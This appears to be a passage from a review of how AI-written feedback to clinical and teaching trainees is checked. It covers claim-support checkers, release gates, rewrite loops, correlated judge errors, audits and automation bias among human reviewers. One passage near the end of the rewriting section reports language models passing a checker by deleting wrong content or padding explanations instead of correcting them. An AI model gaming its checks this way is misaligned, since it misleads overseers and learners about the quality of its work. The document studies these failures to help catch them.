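To check feedback on a consultation or a patient's notes, which can't be run like code, a checker has to read the claim alongside a passage and decide whether the passage is enough to establish it. For example, feedback might tell a trainee, "You interrupted the patient twice and never returned to her chest pain", and quote one interruption. The quotation is genuine, but it supports only part of the sentence. To confirm that the trainee never returned to the chest pain, the checker needs the rest of the transcript.

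Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with clinical guidelines. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to attach a quotation to every claim. After checking that the quotations were genuine, the researchers gave another language model only the question, the claim and its quotations. This second model classified each claim as fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. The table shows results for four of the fourteen models as percentages of all their claims.

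| Model | Had a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supported the claim | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Checking only whether quotations were genuine would have shown almost no difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported twice as many claims. Most of the quotations that didn't fully support a claim supported it partially, typically by covering only some of its details.

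The last column suggests that many of these claims were true. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The model had often made claims that the guidelines supported but quoted the wrong part. A check that looks only at the supplied quotations will therefore reject many true claims. A check that searches the whole record should reject fewer, but it has to find the right passages.

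### VeriFact and the patient's record

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a checker that does this search, comparing text about a patient with the patient's electronic health record. They designed it for hospital documents rather than feedback to trainees, but AI feedback on a trainee's discharge summary would contain many of the same kinds of claims.

VeriFact splits the text into sentences or short claims that each state one thing. It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts from the notes. A language model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts, and gives a reason.

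In one example, an AI-written summary stated that a 77-year-old man had needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure. VeriFact marked the claim as not supported. A simple search for "intubated" would have missed the error, because the man was intubated and only the stated reason was wrong.

To test the system, Chung and colleagues collected 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a language model. Three of 25 clinicians judged each statement against the notes, and the majority verdict became the reference answer. The judging took 1,618 hours in total, which is one reason hospitals would like to automate it. The table gives the results for the AI-written summaries.

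| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the majority verdict | Two clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

VeriFact's rate and the clinicians' rate are almost the same on short claims. The abstract suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but it compares 92.7% with 88.5%, and those figures are for different units.

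Even within a row, the comparison favours VeriFact, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one other person. The published rates imply that the average clinician agreed with the majority on about 94% of short claims and 92% of sentences. Those estimates slightly overstate the clinicians' agreement, because their own votes helped form the majority. VeriFact's rates are also overstated, because they come from the best of 72 combinations of settings on the same data. Read cautiously, the results suggest that VeriFact came close to an individual clinician on AI-written summaries.

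In the harder cases that matter most to a checker, where at least one of the three clinicians judged a statement to be unsupported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. That is about the rate expected if every such statement split the clinicians two to one. Unanimous rejections were therefore probably rare, and the reference answer for a disputed claim often depended on one vote.

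VeriFact also had trouble distinguishing claims that the notes contradict from claims they don't mention, and tended to label both "not supported". The difference matters in training because a contradicted claim is an error, but an unmentioned one may be something the instructor saw at the bedside. On clinician-written summaries, which drew on information missing from the database, agreement on short claims was only 79.2% even after the researchers merged the two categories.

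Splitting text into claims caused errors of its own. One summary listed several tests and then several diseases that they had ruled out. VeriFact turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which such a scan can't detect. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found in *FactEHR* that, when splitting clinical notes into facts, Gemini produced relevant and correct ones, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. VeriFact used Llama 3.1 both to split the text and to judge the claims, and the same model had written the summaries.

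VeriFact doesn't detect omissions. To find them, clinicians in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* list the key facts in advance, and several language models then vote on whether a summary includes each one. The models' verdicts agreed with the majority view of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. An instructor could write a similar list for feedback, such as the three faults that any comment on a trainee's handover should mention.

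Other checkers use language models less. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) converts each statement into an item, an attribute, a value and a time, then compares these with the record using fixed rules. If a summary gives Tuesday's potassium level as 5.8 and the record has 3.8, a fixed rule will catch the difference every time. The researchers acknowledge that their rules cover rare specialties poorly and that results depend on how well the software extracts the statements.

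Clinicians can also check this kind of text by hand. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, a language model explained another model's predictions about patients returning to the emergency department. Evaluators checked whether the explanations were grounded, but not whether they were faithful. They looked up each cited feature, such as a heart rate of 120, in the patient's record. They also looked for social circumstances, such as homelessness, that the language model might have inferred from demographic data.

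The VeriFact study appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, and a public version of its labelled statements, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), lets other researchers test their checkers on the same material. Using such a checker on feedback to trainees would require comparing the feedback with the trainee's summary as well as the patient's notes. For the comment "You left out the patient's penicillin allergy", the notes are needed to confirm the allergy and the summary to check whether the trainee left it out.

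### Feedback on what trainees say

Transcripts would allow similar checks on feedback about consultations and teamwork, but researchers seem to have done few of them. In the closest example, *Feasibility of large language models for assessing and coaching surgeons' non-technical skills*, Obuseh, Singh and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 robot-assisted operations by practising surgeons. They gave two small language models transcripts of 709 exchanges that had tested the surgeons' communication, leadership or similar skills. The models classified each exchange as exemplary or not and wrote coaching feedback.

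The researchers compared the classifications with expert ratings but didn't report checking the feedback's statements against the transcripts, and they left large-scale expert review for later. The classifications alone are concerning, because only 33% of the exchanges that Llama 3.1 marked as less than exemplary had received that rating from the experts. In the test set of 701 exchanges, this works out to about 190 criticisms, roughly 125 of them of surgeons whom the experts had given the top mark.

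Checking quotations wouldn't catch most of these. If a surgeon says "Can someone get suction?" and the feedback criticises the surgeon for not addressing anyone by name, the quotation is genuine and supports the observation. But the experts may have considered the request clear, because only one person in the room could have been handling the suction.

### When the transcript or record is wrong

A transcript of a busy operating room can contain words that nobody spoke. The team behind the surgical triplets studied this problem in an earlier project on detecting when trainers give trainees spoken feedback, *Automating Feedback Analysis in Surgical Training* (Nasriddinov, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024). The project used almost 79 hours of recordings from 33 operations, and background noise caused the speech recognition software to insert short utterances such as "Yeah", "good" and "thank you".

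These invented words could easily mislead a checker. If the software transcribes machine noise as "good" at the moment a trainee places a stitch, an AI-written message saying "Your trainer approved of this stitch" would match the transcript and pass a support test. An invented "Yeah" could make it seem that the trainee had acknowledged a warning.

The researchers removed invented speech by comparing voices. They collected at least five clear samples from each trainer and trainee, and software converted these samples and every later segment of speech into lists of numbers representing the voice. If a segment's average similarity to both people was below 0.2, the system dropped it. Otherwise, it assigned the segment to the person whose voice was closer.

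The filter raised the F1 score for detecting feedback from 0.58 to 0.66. The published version of the study (2025) describes this 0.08 gain as an improvement of about 14%, which is relative to the original score. Adding the speakers' roles raised the score to 0.79. The test set contained only five operations, and the 0.66 has a reported spread of ±0.18, so the gain could be quite different in another hospital.

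The filter also removes speech from everyone except the trainer and the trainee. If a nurse warns that the patient's blood pressure is falling, the warning will be missing from the transcript, and false feedback such as "Nobody told you about the blood pressure" will match it. Comparing voices also can't correct real speech that the software has misheard, such as "don't" transcribed as "do".

Chung and colleagues note that patient records can also contain misdiagnoses, miscommunication and outdated information that clinicians have copied from one note to the next. A later note may correct a mistake, but VeriFact can still retrieve the old one and treat it as true. If clinicians have copied a mistaken allergy into ten notes, a search may return ten passages that support it and miss the one that corrects it. Each note's date and author help a reviewer trace such a claim to its first appearance.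 To check a transcript, the reviewer can go back to the audio, which takes only a few seconds if the software has saved the time of each utterance.

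## Deciding what is released after a check

A check only labels a message as passed or failed, so the developer still has to decide what the learner receives when a message fails. The developer can withhold the message, delete the faulty claim, have the language model rewrite the message, or send it to a person. A fixed template can serve as the fallback. The best choice depends partly on how many of the stopped messages are faulty.

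### What a release gate lets through

Suppose a system writes 1,000 messages, of which 100 are faulty. The check catches 80 of these and wrongly stops 45 of the 900 sound ones. The gate releases the other 20 faulty messages and 855 sound ones, so 20 of 875, or 2.3%, are faulty. In general,

$$\text{faulty share of released messages}=\frac{e\,m}{e\,m+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

where *e* is the share of messages that were faulty before the check, *m* is the share of faulty messages that the check misses (here 0.20), and *f* is the share of sound messages that it stops (here 0.05). The table applies the same check to 1,000 messages from better and worse writing models.

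| Faulty before the check | Released | Faulty among released | Stopped | Sound among stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 920 | 8 (0.9%) | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| 10% | 875 | 20 (2.3%) | 125 | 45 (36%) |
| 30% | 725 | 60 (8.3%) | 275 | 35 (13%) |
| 60% | 500 | 120 (24%) | 500 | 20 (4%) |

The check catches 80% of the faulty messages in every row, but the share of messages learners receive that are faulty ranges from under 1% to almost a quarter. The first and last rows are close to the rates of texts with a reversed sign that Van den Bulck and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini.

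In that study's employee data, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature wrong for 63% of women and 30% of men. If this were the only error, the gate would stop about 52% of the women's messages and 28% of the men's. Among the released messages, 26% of the women's and 8% of the men's would still be wrong. Women would get fewer messages, and those messages would be wrong more often, even though the check works equally well for both groups.

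### Options for a stopped message

Withholding a message keeps a false statement from the learner, but a trainee who usually gets comments may take silence for approval, so the system should say that it has no feedback for this attempt. It also needs a rule for when the checker itself fails. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with fixed rules, describes one system that recorded "yes" when the judge was unreachable and another that recorded "clean" when the reply was unreadable. It recommends caution when a checker gives no usable answer, unless holding something back is itself harmful. For example, a trainee who isn't warned about a dangerous mistake may soon repeat it on a patient.

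Deleting a claim works if the rest of the message doesn't depend on it, as with the warning about student S04's tired arm. But deleting "Your elbows bent during the compressions, and this counted most against you" from the chest-compression message would leave "You also pushed too fast" as the only fault, and the trainee would conclude that speed was the main problem. Wang's source gate deleted the unverified code but kept the diagnosis, which is the opposite mistake. Software should check a shortened message again, including for omissions.

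A person can compare each stopped message with the recording and correct it. At three minutes each, the 125 stopped messages would take just over six hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a way to reduce this work, used in a tool for checking feedback on student programs. Instructors' corrections become rules specifying which edit the software makes under which condition, so one correction can apply to many similar messages.

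A template is a set of fixed sentences that software fills in from the feature table, such as "Compression rate: 135 a minute. Target: 100 to 120." *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends using a template when checks find that a text names a feature absent from the prompt, misstates whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or omits the most influential feature. In the paper's example, a small language model attributed a loan applicant's 94% predicted risk of default to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the prediction. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had raised the prediction most and equalled the applicant's annual income.

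All three checks would have stopped that text. According to the paper, they require no calls to a language model. But software still needs a way to read a direction from free prose, and the methods described earlier use a language model for this.

A template can't reverse a sign, but it copies any error in the table. If the pose software has confused the left and right elbows, the template will name the wrong elbow too. Templates therefore suit messages that disagree with the attributions. When the video contradicts a message, a template or a rewrite from the same table may repeat the error, so the message should go to a person or stay unreleased.

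### When rewriting does more good than harm

Rewriting is cheap and still gives the learner a specific message, but it can damage sound text that the check stopped by mistake. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when it is worthwhile. Let *π* be the share of stopped texts that are really faulty, *R* the share of those that a rewrite repairs, and *D* the share of sound texts that it damages. Rewriting helps overall if *πR* is greater than (1 − *π*)*D*, which means

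$$\pi>\frac{D}{R+D}$$

In the example with 100 faulty messages, *π* is 80/125, or 0.64. If a rewrite repairs half of the faulty texts and damages a tenth of the sound ones, *π* is above the threshold of 0.17, so rewriting is worthwhile.

In Hegde's own results, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, repaired only 12.3% of its wrong solutions to maths problems, and no rewriting policy improved its accuracy significantly. Even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have raised accuracy by only an estimated five percentage points. Newer models repair explanations of SHAP values much more often.

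### Narrator, evaluator and critic

In March 2026, He and Martens tested a system that rewrites such explanations automatically. A language model called the narrator writes and revises the text. An evaluator runs the extraction check described earlier and reports which features have the wrong rank, sign or value. An optional critic adds instructions, such as which sign to reverse or where to move a sentence. One version uses fixed rules to generate these instructions, and another also uses a language model to summarise them. A second optional component, the coherence agent, suggests how to improve the text's flow.

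The test used 20 cases from each of five datasets, which covered school results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. An older DeepSeek model wrote the 100 starting texts, each covering four features. He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. Five language models then took turns filling every role in the system. The three rounds include the evaluation of the starting texts, so each text was rewritten at most twice.

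The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a narrator and an evaluator. The number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 to 6 after the first rewrite and to 3 after the second. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99%.

The table shows how many of the 100 texts the evaluator still judged unfaithful at the end. In each cell, the first number is for a single evaluator and the second for a majority vote among five evaluators, each using a different language model.

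| Language model | Evaluator only | Language-model critic | Rule-based critic | Rule-based critic and coherence agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 / 1 | 9 / 6 | 8 / 6 | 25 / 20 |
| GPT-5 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 | 10 / 8 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 / 15 | 5 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 24 / 32 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 / 7 | 8 / 3 | 5 / 8 | 41 / 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 / 15 | 13 / 7 | 12 / 8 | 35 / 27 |

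The critic helped DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama, which often couldn't correct a feature's value when told only that it was wrong. Unclear reports that left out the right value accounted for 10 of DeepSeek's 14 remaining failures. Claude and GPT-5 could apparently find the correct entry in the table themselves. Handschuh and colleagues also found that specific instructions help when a language model drafts formal rules. The first repair succeeded in 10 of 10 cases when the request specified the fix, compared with 5 of 10 when it didn't.

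Specific instructions can also prevent a repair. For the text that introduced its least important feature with "most critically", the critic's instructions to the narrator were to move a sentence already in the right place and change nothing else, so the text stayed the same in every round. Handschuh and colleagues' repair loop avoids such wasted attempts by stopping when the same fault message comes back twice.

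Some errors persisted because the SHAP values went against common sense. In one student's case, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the text presented it as a disadvantage. Rewriting fixed most errors of this kind, though one remained in DeepSeek's text at the end.

The coherence agent introduced new errors. It suggested moving an unfavourable factor after all the favourable ones, which made the text smoother but changed the apparent order of importance. It also sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. Mistral's rank accuracy fell from 90% to 77% with the rule-based critic and the coherence agent. Some of the damage may have come from unnecessary rewriting, because the versions with a coherence agent kept revising texts that were already faithful. Developers who want smoother prose should edit the style first and check faithfulness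 last.

### What voting and extra rounds changed

Allowing up to nine rewrites instead of two made little difference for most models. At the end, the evaluators still flagged 27 texts across the five models' runs. He and Martens attribute 23 of these to the evaluator misreading text that was at least arguably faithful, and the other four to confusing instructions from the critic. Most of the flagged texts therefore needed a more accurate evaluator more than another rewrite.

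Majority voting corrected some of these misreadings. It reduced Claude's final count from 3 to 1 and Mistral's from 21 to 7 in the version without a critic. But it made DeepSeek's results worse in most versions, apparently because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the other models could outvote it. He and Martens examined 18 texts that the majority still misread in the Claude experiments. DeepSeek had read 13 of them correctly, and four were not read correctly by any model. Voting also raised the cost of the Claude experiments from €10.70 to €31.80, or from about 2 to 6 cents per text per version of the system.

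The 90% reduction applies only to errors that the evaluator can detect, because the evaluator decided both when a text was finished and how it scored. Based on the 2024 test, in which the errors were easy to catch, He and Martens considered unfaithful texts that the evaluator had passed to be rare, and they deliberately left them out. Some of the other 97 texts may therefore contain errors that the evaluator missed.

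### Rewriting until the checker accepts

Suppose the system in the first example rewrites each of its 125 stopped messages until it passes. If every new draft has the same 10% chance of being faulty, the final 1,000 messages will include about 23 faulty ones, so the faulty share stays at 2.3%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability of releasing a sound message within *N* drafts:

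$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

Here *s* is the chance that a draft passes, and *a* is the chance that it is both sound and passes. In the example these are 0.875 and 0.855. The probability of releasing a sound message is 85.5% with one draft and 96.2% with two, but it can never exceed *a*/*s*, or 97.7%. Further attempts make it less likely that no message is released, but they don't make the released messages more reliable.

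Some messages are harder to write correctly than others, so rewriting rejected messages until they pass can raise the overall error rate. Suppose that 800 of the messages have a 2.5% chance of being faulty and the other 200 have a 40% chance. The gate still releases 20 faulty messages out of 875 the first time. But if the system rewrites the other 125 until they pass, about 9 of them, or 7%, will be faulty, which is three times the rate among messages that passed at once. This assumes that the narrator makes a fresh attempt each time. Giving it useful feedback would lower the rate.

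*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with maths problems. A language model wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and the checker compared only the final answer with the correct one. Mathematicians then reviewed samples of 100 accepted solutions. They judged 28% to be wrong when a solution had passed within two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Accepted feedback is probably also wrong more often after more attempts, because a text that fails repeatedly is more likely to be a hard case. The exact percentages don't carry over, because the attempts were independent solutions rather than revisions, and checking only the answer misses a lot of faulty reasoning.

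A narrator that receives the checker's feedback can pass the check by deleting a wrong number instead of correcting it, but it can also pass by adding material. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured how often different checkers chose the worse of two explanations. A checker that couldn't detect padding chose the worse one 20.8% of the time, because it favoured explanations that cited everything over precise ones. A similar checker for suctioning feedback might choose a message that lists 40 measurements over one that names the three that mattered.

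Two rewrites are a reasonable limit, since most of the improvement in He and Martens' test came within the first two. If a message still fails the check, the system can use a template or ask a person. It should also record the number of rewrites so that reviewers can look more closely at messages that needed them.

### When a second check helps

Suppose the developer adds a second check that also misses 20% of faulty messages and stops 5% of sound ones. If the two checks' mistakes are independent, 4% of faulty messages get past both (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). The system then releases 4 faulty messages and about 812 sound ones, so the faulty share of released messages falls to 0.5%. It also stops 88 sound messages instead of 45.

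This multiplication works only if the second check is as likely to catch an error that the first one missed as any other error. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

If the second check misses 14 of the 20 faulty messages that the first missed and only 6 of the other 80, its overall miss rate is still 20%, but the system releases 14 faulty messages instead of 4.

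Language models' errors overlap a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models' errors were more strongly correlated.

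Asking the same models again can make released answers less reliable. In one set of maths answers that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote makes those answers more likely to be accepted. The vote lowers the reliability of released answers if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

Developers should test a second checker on the errors that the first one missed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes such a test for olympiad proofs. The first checker accepted eight incorrect proofs. One candidate for the second checker caught six of them, but another caught only two. Two of the eight passed all three checkers.

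Two checks that use different information can together catch more errors than they would if their mistakes were independent. Handschuh and colleagues report a blind test of an invoice-payment system built at a hackathon. Of 600 invoices that should have been refused, a language model alone would have paid 337, and code checks alone would have paid 174. If their mistakes had been independent, about 98 invoices would have got past both, but only 29 did.

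Comparing feedback with the video and with the SHAP values also uses different information, but multiplying the two checks' miss rates doesn't give the chance that an error passes both, because only one of the checks can catch some errors, such as naming the wrong elbow.

### What a small audit can prove

In an audit, people carefully check a random sample of messages to estimate the error rate among all of them. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* messages is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

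$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

An audit that finds no errors in 20 messages can't rule out a true error rate of 13.9%.

| Messages audited | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The release gate in the first example let through 20 faulty messages, yet an audit of 20 released messages would find no errors about 63% of the time. To show that the error rate is below 1%, auditors would need to check about 300 messages and find no errors. Those messages should come from different learners, because ten messages about one student's recordings may all repeat the same pose error and provide little more evidence than one.

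A system whose mistakes could lead to unsafe practice needs both a check on every message and an audit of a sample. The check can stop a faulty message before a learner sees it, but its records can't show how many faulty messages it missed. Auditors can estimate that number if they use the original evidence, though an audit doesn't protect learners whose messages fall outside the sample. The auditors should sample stopped messages as well as released ones, because only the stopped messages show how often the check rejects sound feedback.

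An overall audit can also miss a problem in a small group. If one learner in ten belongs to the group, a random sample of 100 messages will include only about ten of theirs. Even if none of those ten contained an error, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be 26%. Auditors can sample extra messages from such groups, and extra messages that needed rewriting, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. They should start a new audit whenever the developer changes the language model, the prompt or the upstream model, because the old sample came from a system that learners no longer use.

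## What instructors and learners notice

Many systems rely on a person to catch what software misses. An instructor may receive only the messages that a check has stopped, or may have to approve every message before a learner reads it. Both arrangements depend on the instructor noticing the errors that matter.

### Reviewing feedback without touching the code

Before building their tool, Tang and colleagues (*ValiAssist*) watched ten people with teaching experience review AI-written feedback on an introductory Python exercise. Each message appeared beside the student's program. Each reviewer had 12 minutes to send, edit or discard as many messages as they chose. The researchers counted 178 review episodes, or about one every 40 seconds per reviewer.

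In 54 episodes (30%), the reviewer settled the message without interacting with the program, and nine of the ten reviewers did this at least once. In 103 (58%), the reviewer moved between the program and the message, often revising the text and then checking it against the code again. In the remaining 21 (12%), the reviewer worked through the program first and then judged the message.

The researchers inferred this from cursor positions, selected text, clicks and what the reviewers said aloud. They didn't track gaze, so some reviewers may have read a program without touching it. They also didn't count how many messages were false, so the episodes can't show whether reviewers who skipped the code let more errors through. But comments from those who did look at the code suggest that the others could have missed problems that can't be found by reading the message alone. One reviewer changed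 a message that "didn't really make sense for the code that was there", and another rewrote messages that failed to mention the student's main mistake.

A short Python program fits on one screen, but a recording takes time to watch. One suctioning cycle in Phan and colleagues' examples lasts just over two minutes, so an instructor who spends 40 seconds on each message can't have watched all of it. To check even part of the cycle, the instructor needs a timestamp for each movement the feedback describes.

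### What teachers change

In a study outside the laboratory, 117 teachers reviewed 1,349 AI-written drafts of feedback on students' short answers and sent 77.8% of them unchanged (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*). About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth edited roughly two thirds of theirs.

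The half of teachers who edited no drafts may still have been paying attention, since many teachers reviewed only a few. If every draft had the same 22% chance of needing an edit, a teacher who reviewed three would have a 47% chance of editing none. The teachers had also already judged each answer, because the platform asked them to mark it as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the language model wrote anything. The researchers didn't measure the drafts' accuracy, so the high approval rate could reflect good drafts, inattentive teachers or both.

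Teachers tended to edit longer drafts, cutting them from 48 words to 41 on average, and often replaced an explanation with a simple correction. Software given only the draft, without the student's answer, could partly predict which drafts teachers would edit, with an AUC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance). The 95% interval runs from 0.54 to 0.77, so the true figure may be lower. If the draft alone helps predict edits, teachers are probably reacting in part to length and style, which would not alert them to a false sentence that looks ordinary.

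Tang and colleagues found similar priorities when they asked 12 instructors to write general rules for AI feedback. Of the 83 rules, 28 were about keeping feedback short and 20 were about not giving away the solution. The researchers sorted the rules into ten categories, none of which covers whether the feedback is true. This may be partly because truth is hard to turn into a rule. An instructor can tell software to remove closing encouragement from every message, but an instruction to "remove false statements" doesn't specify how to identify them.

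### Tutors who supervised an AI tutor

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform for schools, is the most careful classroom test of human approval of AI messages. The study involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools in May and June 2025. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it.

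LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. The 17 tutors approved 74.4% unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Most of the edits had little to do with accuracy. Tutors changed the pace in 44% of them, typically because a pupil who had found the answer didn't want more questions about it, and the tone in another 20%.

The researchers report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One LearnLM draft gave a pupil's answer as "Certain", which the tutor changed to "Impossible". Another was partly in Chinese characters. The researchers found these errors by having tutors recheck the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. They don't describe a second review of the 2,691 drafts that were sent unchanged. The audit would have missed any false statement in those drafts, so 0.1% is a minimum.

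The learning results were good. The table gives the estimated share of pupils who answered correctly after each kind of support.

| Support after a wrong answer | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a tutor approving each message | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM's advantage over human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, which is promising but doesn't rule out no difference. The trial also can't show how much the tutors' approval contributed, because no pupils received LearnLM's messages unreviewed.

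LearnLM's task was easier than commenting on technique. The platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer, so it didn't have to infer from a recording what the pupil had done.

### Planted errors

To measure how many errors reviewers miss, researchers have to know where the errors are, which they can do by planting them. No one seems to have published such a test with teachers reviewing feedback, but several studies have tested clinicians.

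In the closest study, published in April 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

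In the release calculation, a check as weak as these physicians would miss 67% of faulty messages. If 100 of 1,000 messages were faulty, 67 would still go out. If the tutors in the Eedi trial had also missed two thirds of LearnLM's factual errors, the true total would be about 15 instead of 5, or 0.4% of the drafts. That is still low, so the trial's conclusion about accuracy would probably hold.

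Training people about AI doesn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician, and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. About 70% did. One group saw only sound suggestions. The other saw suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the cases. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%.

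If those scores cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where everyone saw sound advice, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Bad advice may not account for the whole gap, because the first group saw correct suggestions for those cases, which could have raised its scores above what the physicians would have scored alone.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A senior instructor would probably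 catch more errors in AI feedback than a teaching assistant, but might still miss many. The opening run of correct suggestions is also worrying, because people who review feedback from a good model will see long runs of correct messages too.

None of these experiments varied how much time people had, so they can't show the effect of time pressure, but instructors' working conditions give some reason for concern. In the Eedi trial, 14 of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several pupils at once. This saves money, but it also means each message gets less attention. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Checking a claim about a hand position at 1:14 in a recording is harder than checking that 6 and 9 have a highest common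 factor of 3.

### Warnings and reusable rules

Showing reviewers the language model's reasons is not a reliable remedy. The same review reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered a case, saw a language model's answer and tried again. If the model's answer was biased, the second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse. Showing the physicians the model's reasoning before a third attempt didn't reduce the effect.

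Warnings about particular cases have done better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

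That is encouraging, although Qazi and colleagues scored the physicians' reasoning rather than the number of errors they caught. They also gave the benchmark figure and the lights to the same people, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

The lights could make reviews worse if reviewers check less carefully when they see green. In an invented example, an instructor without lights catches a third of faulty messages. With lights, the instructor catches 80% of those marked red but only 20% of those marked green. If the software marks six out of ten faulty messages red, the instructor will catch 5.6 of the ten on average, compared with 3.3 without lights. If it marks only two red, the instructor will catch 3.2, slightly fewer than without lights. Tests with planted errors will probably make such a system look better than it is. Language models often share each other's mistakes,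 as Kohli found, so three of them may give a green light to an error that a fourth made naturally.

Tang and colleagues tried to make reviewers more active instead. Their tool turns an instructor's edits into general rules. A rule might add an invitation to office hours whenever a student's code has severe problems and the feedback doesn't mention them. The instructor can see which other messages a rule would change, and can correct the rule.

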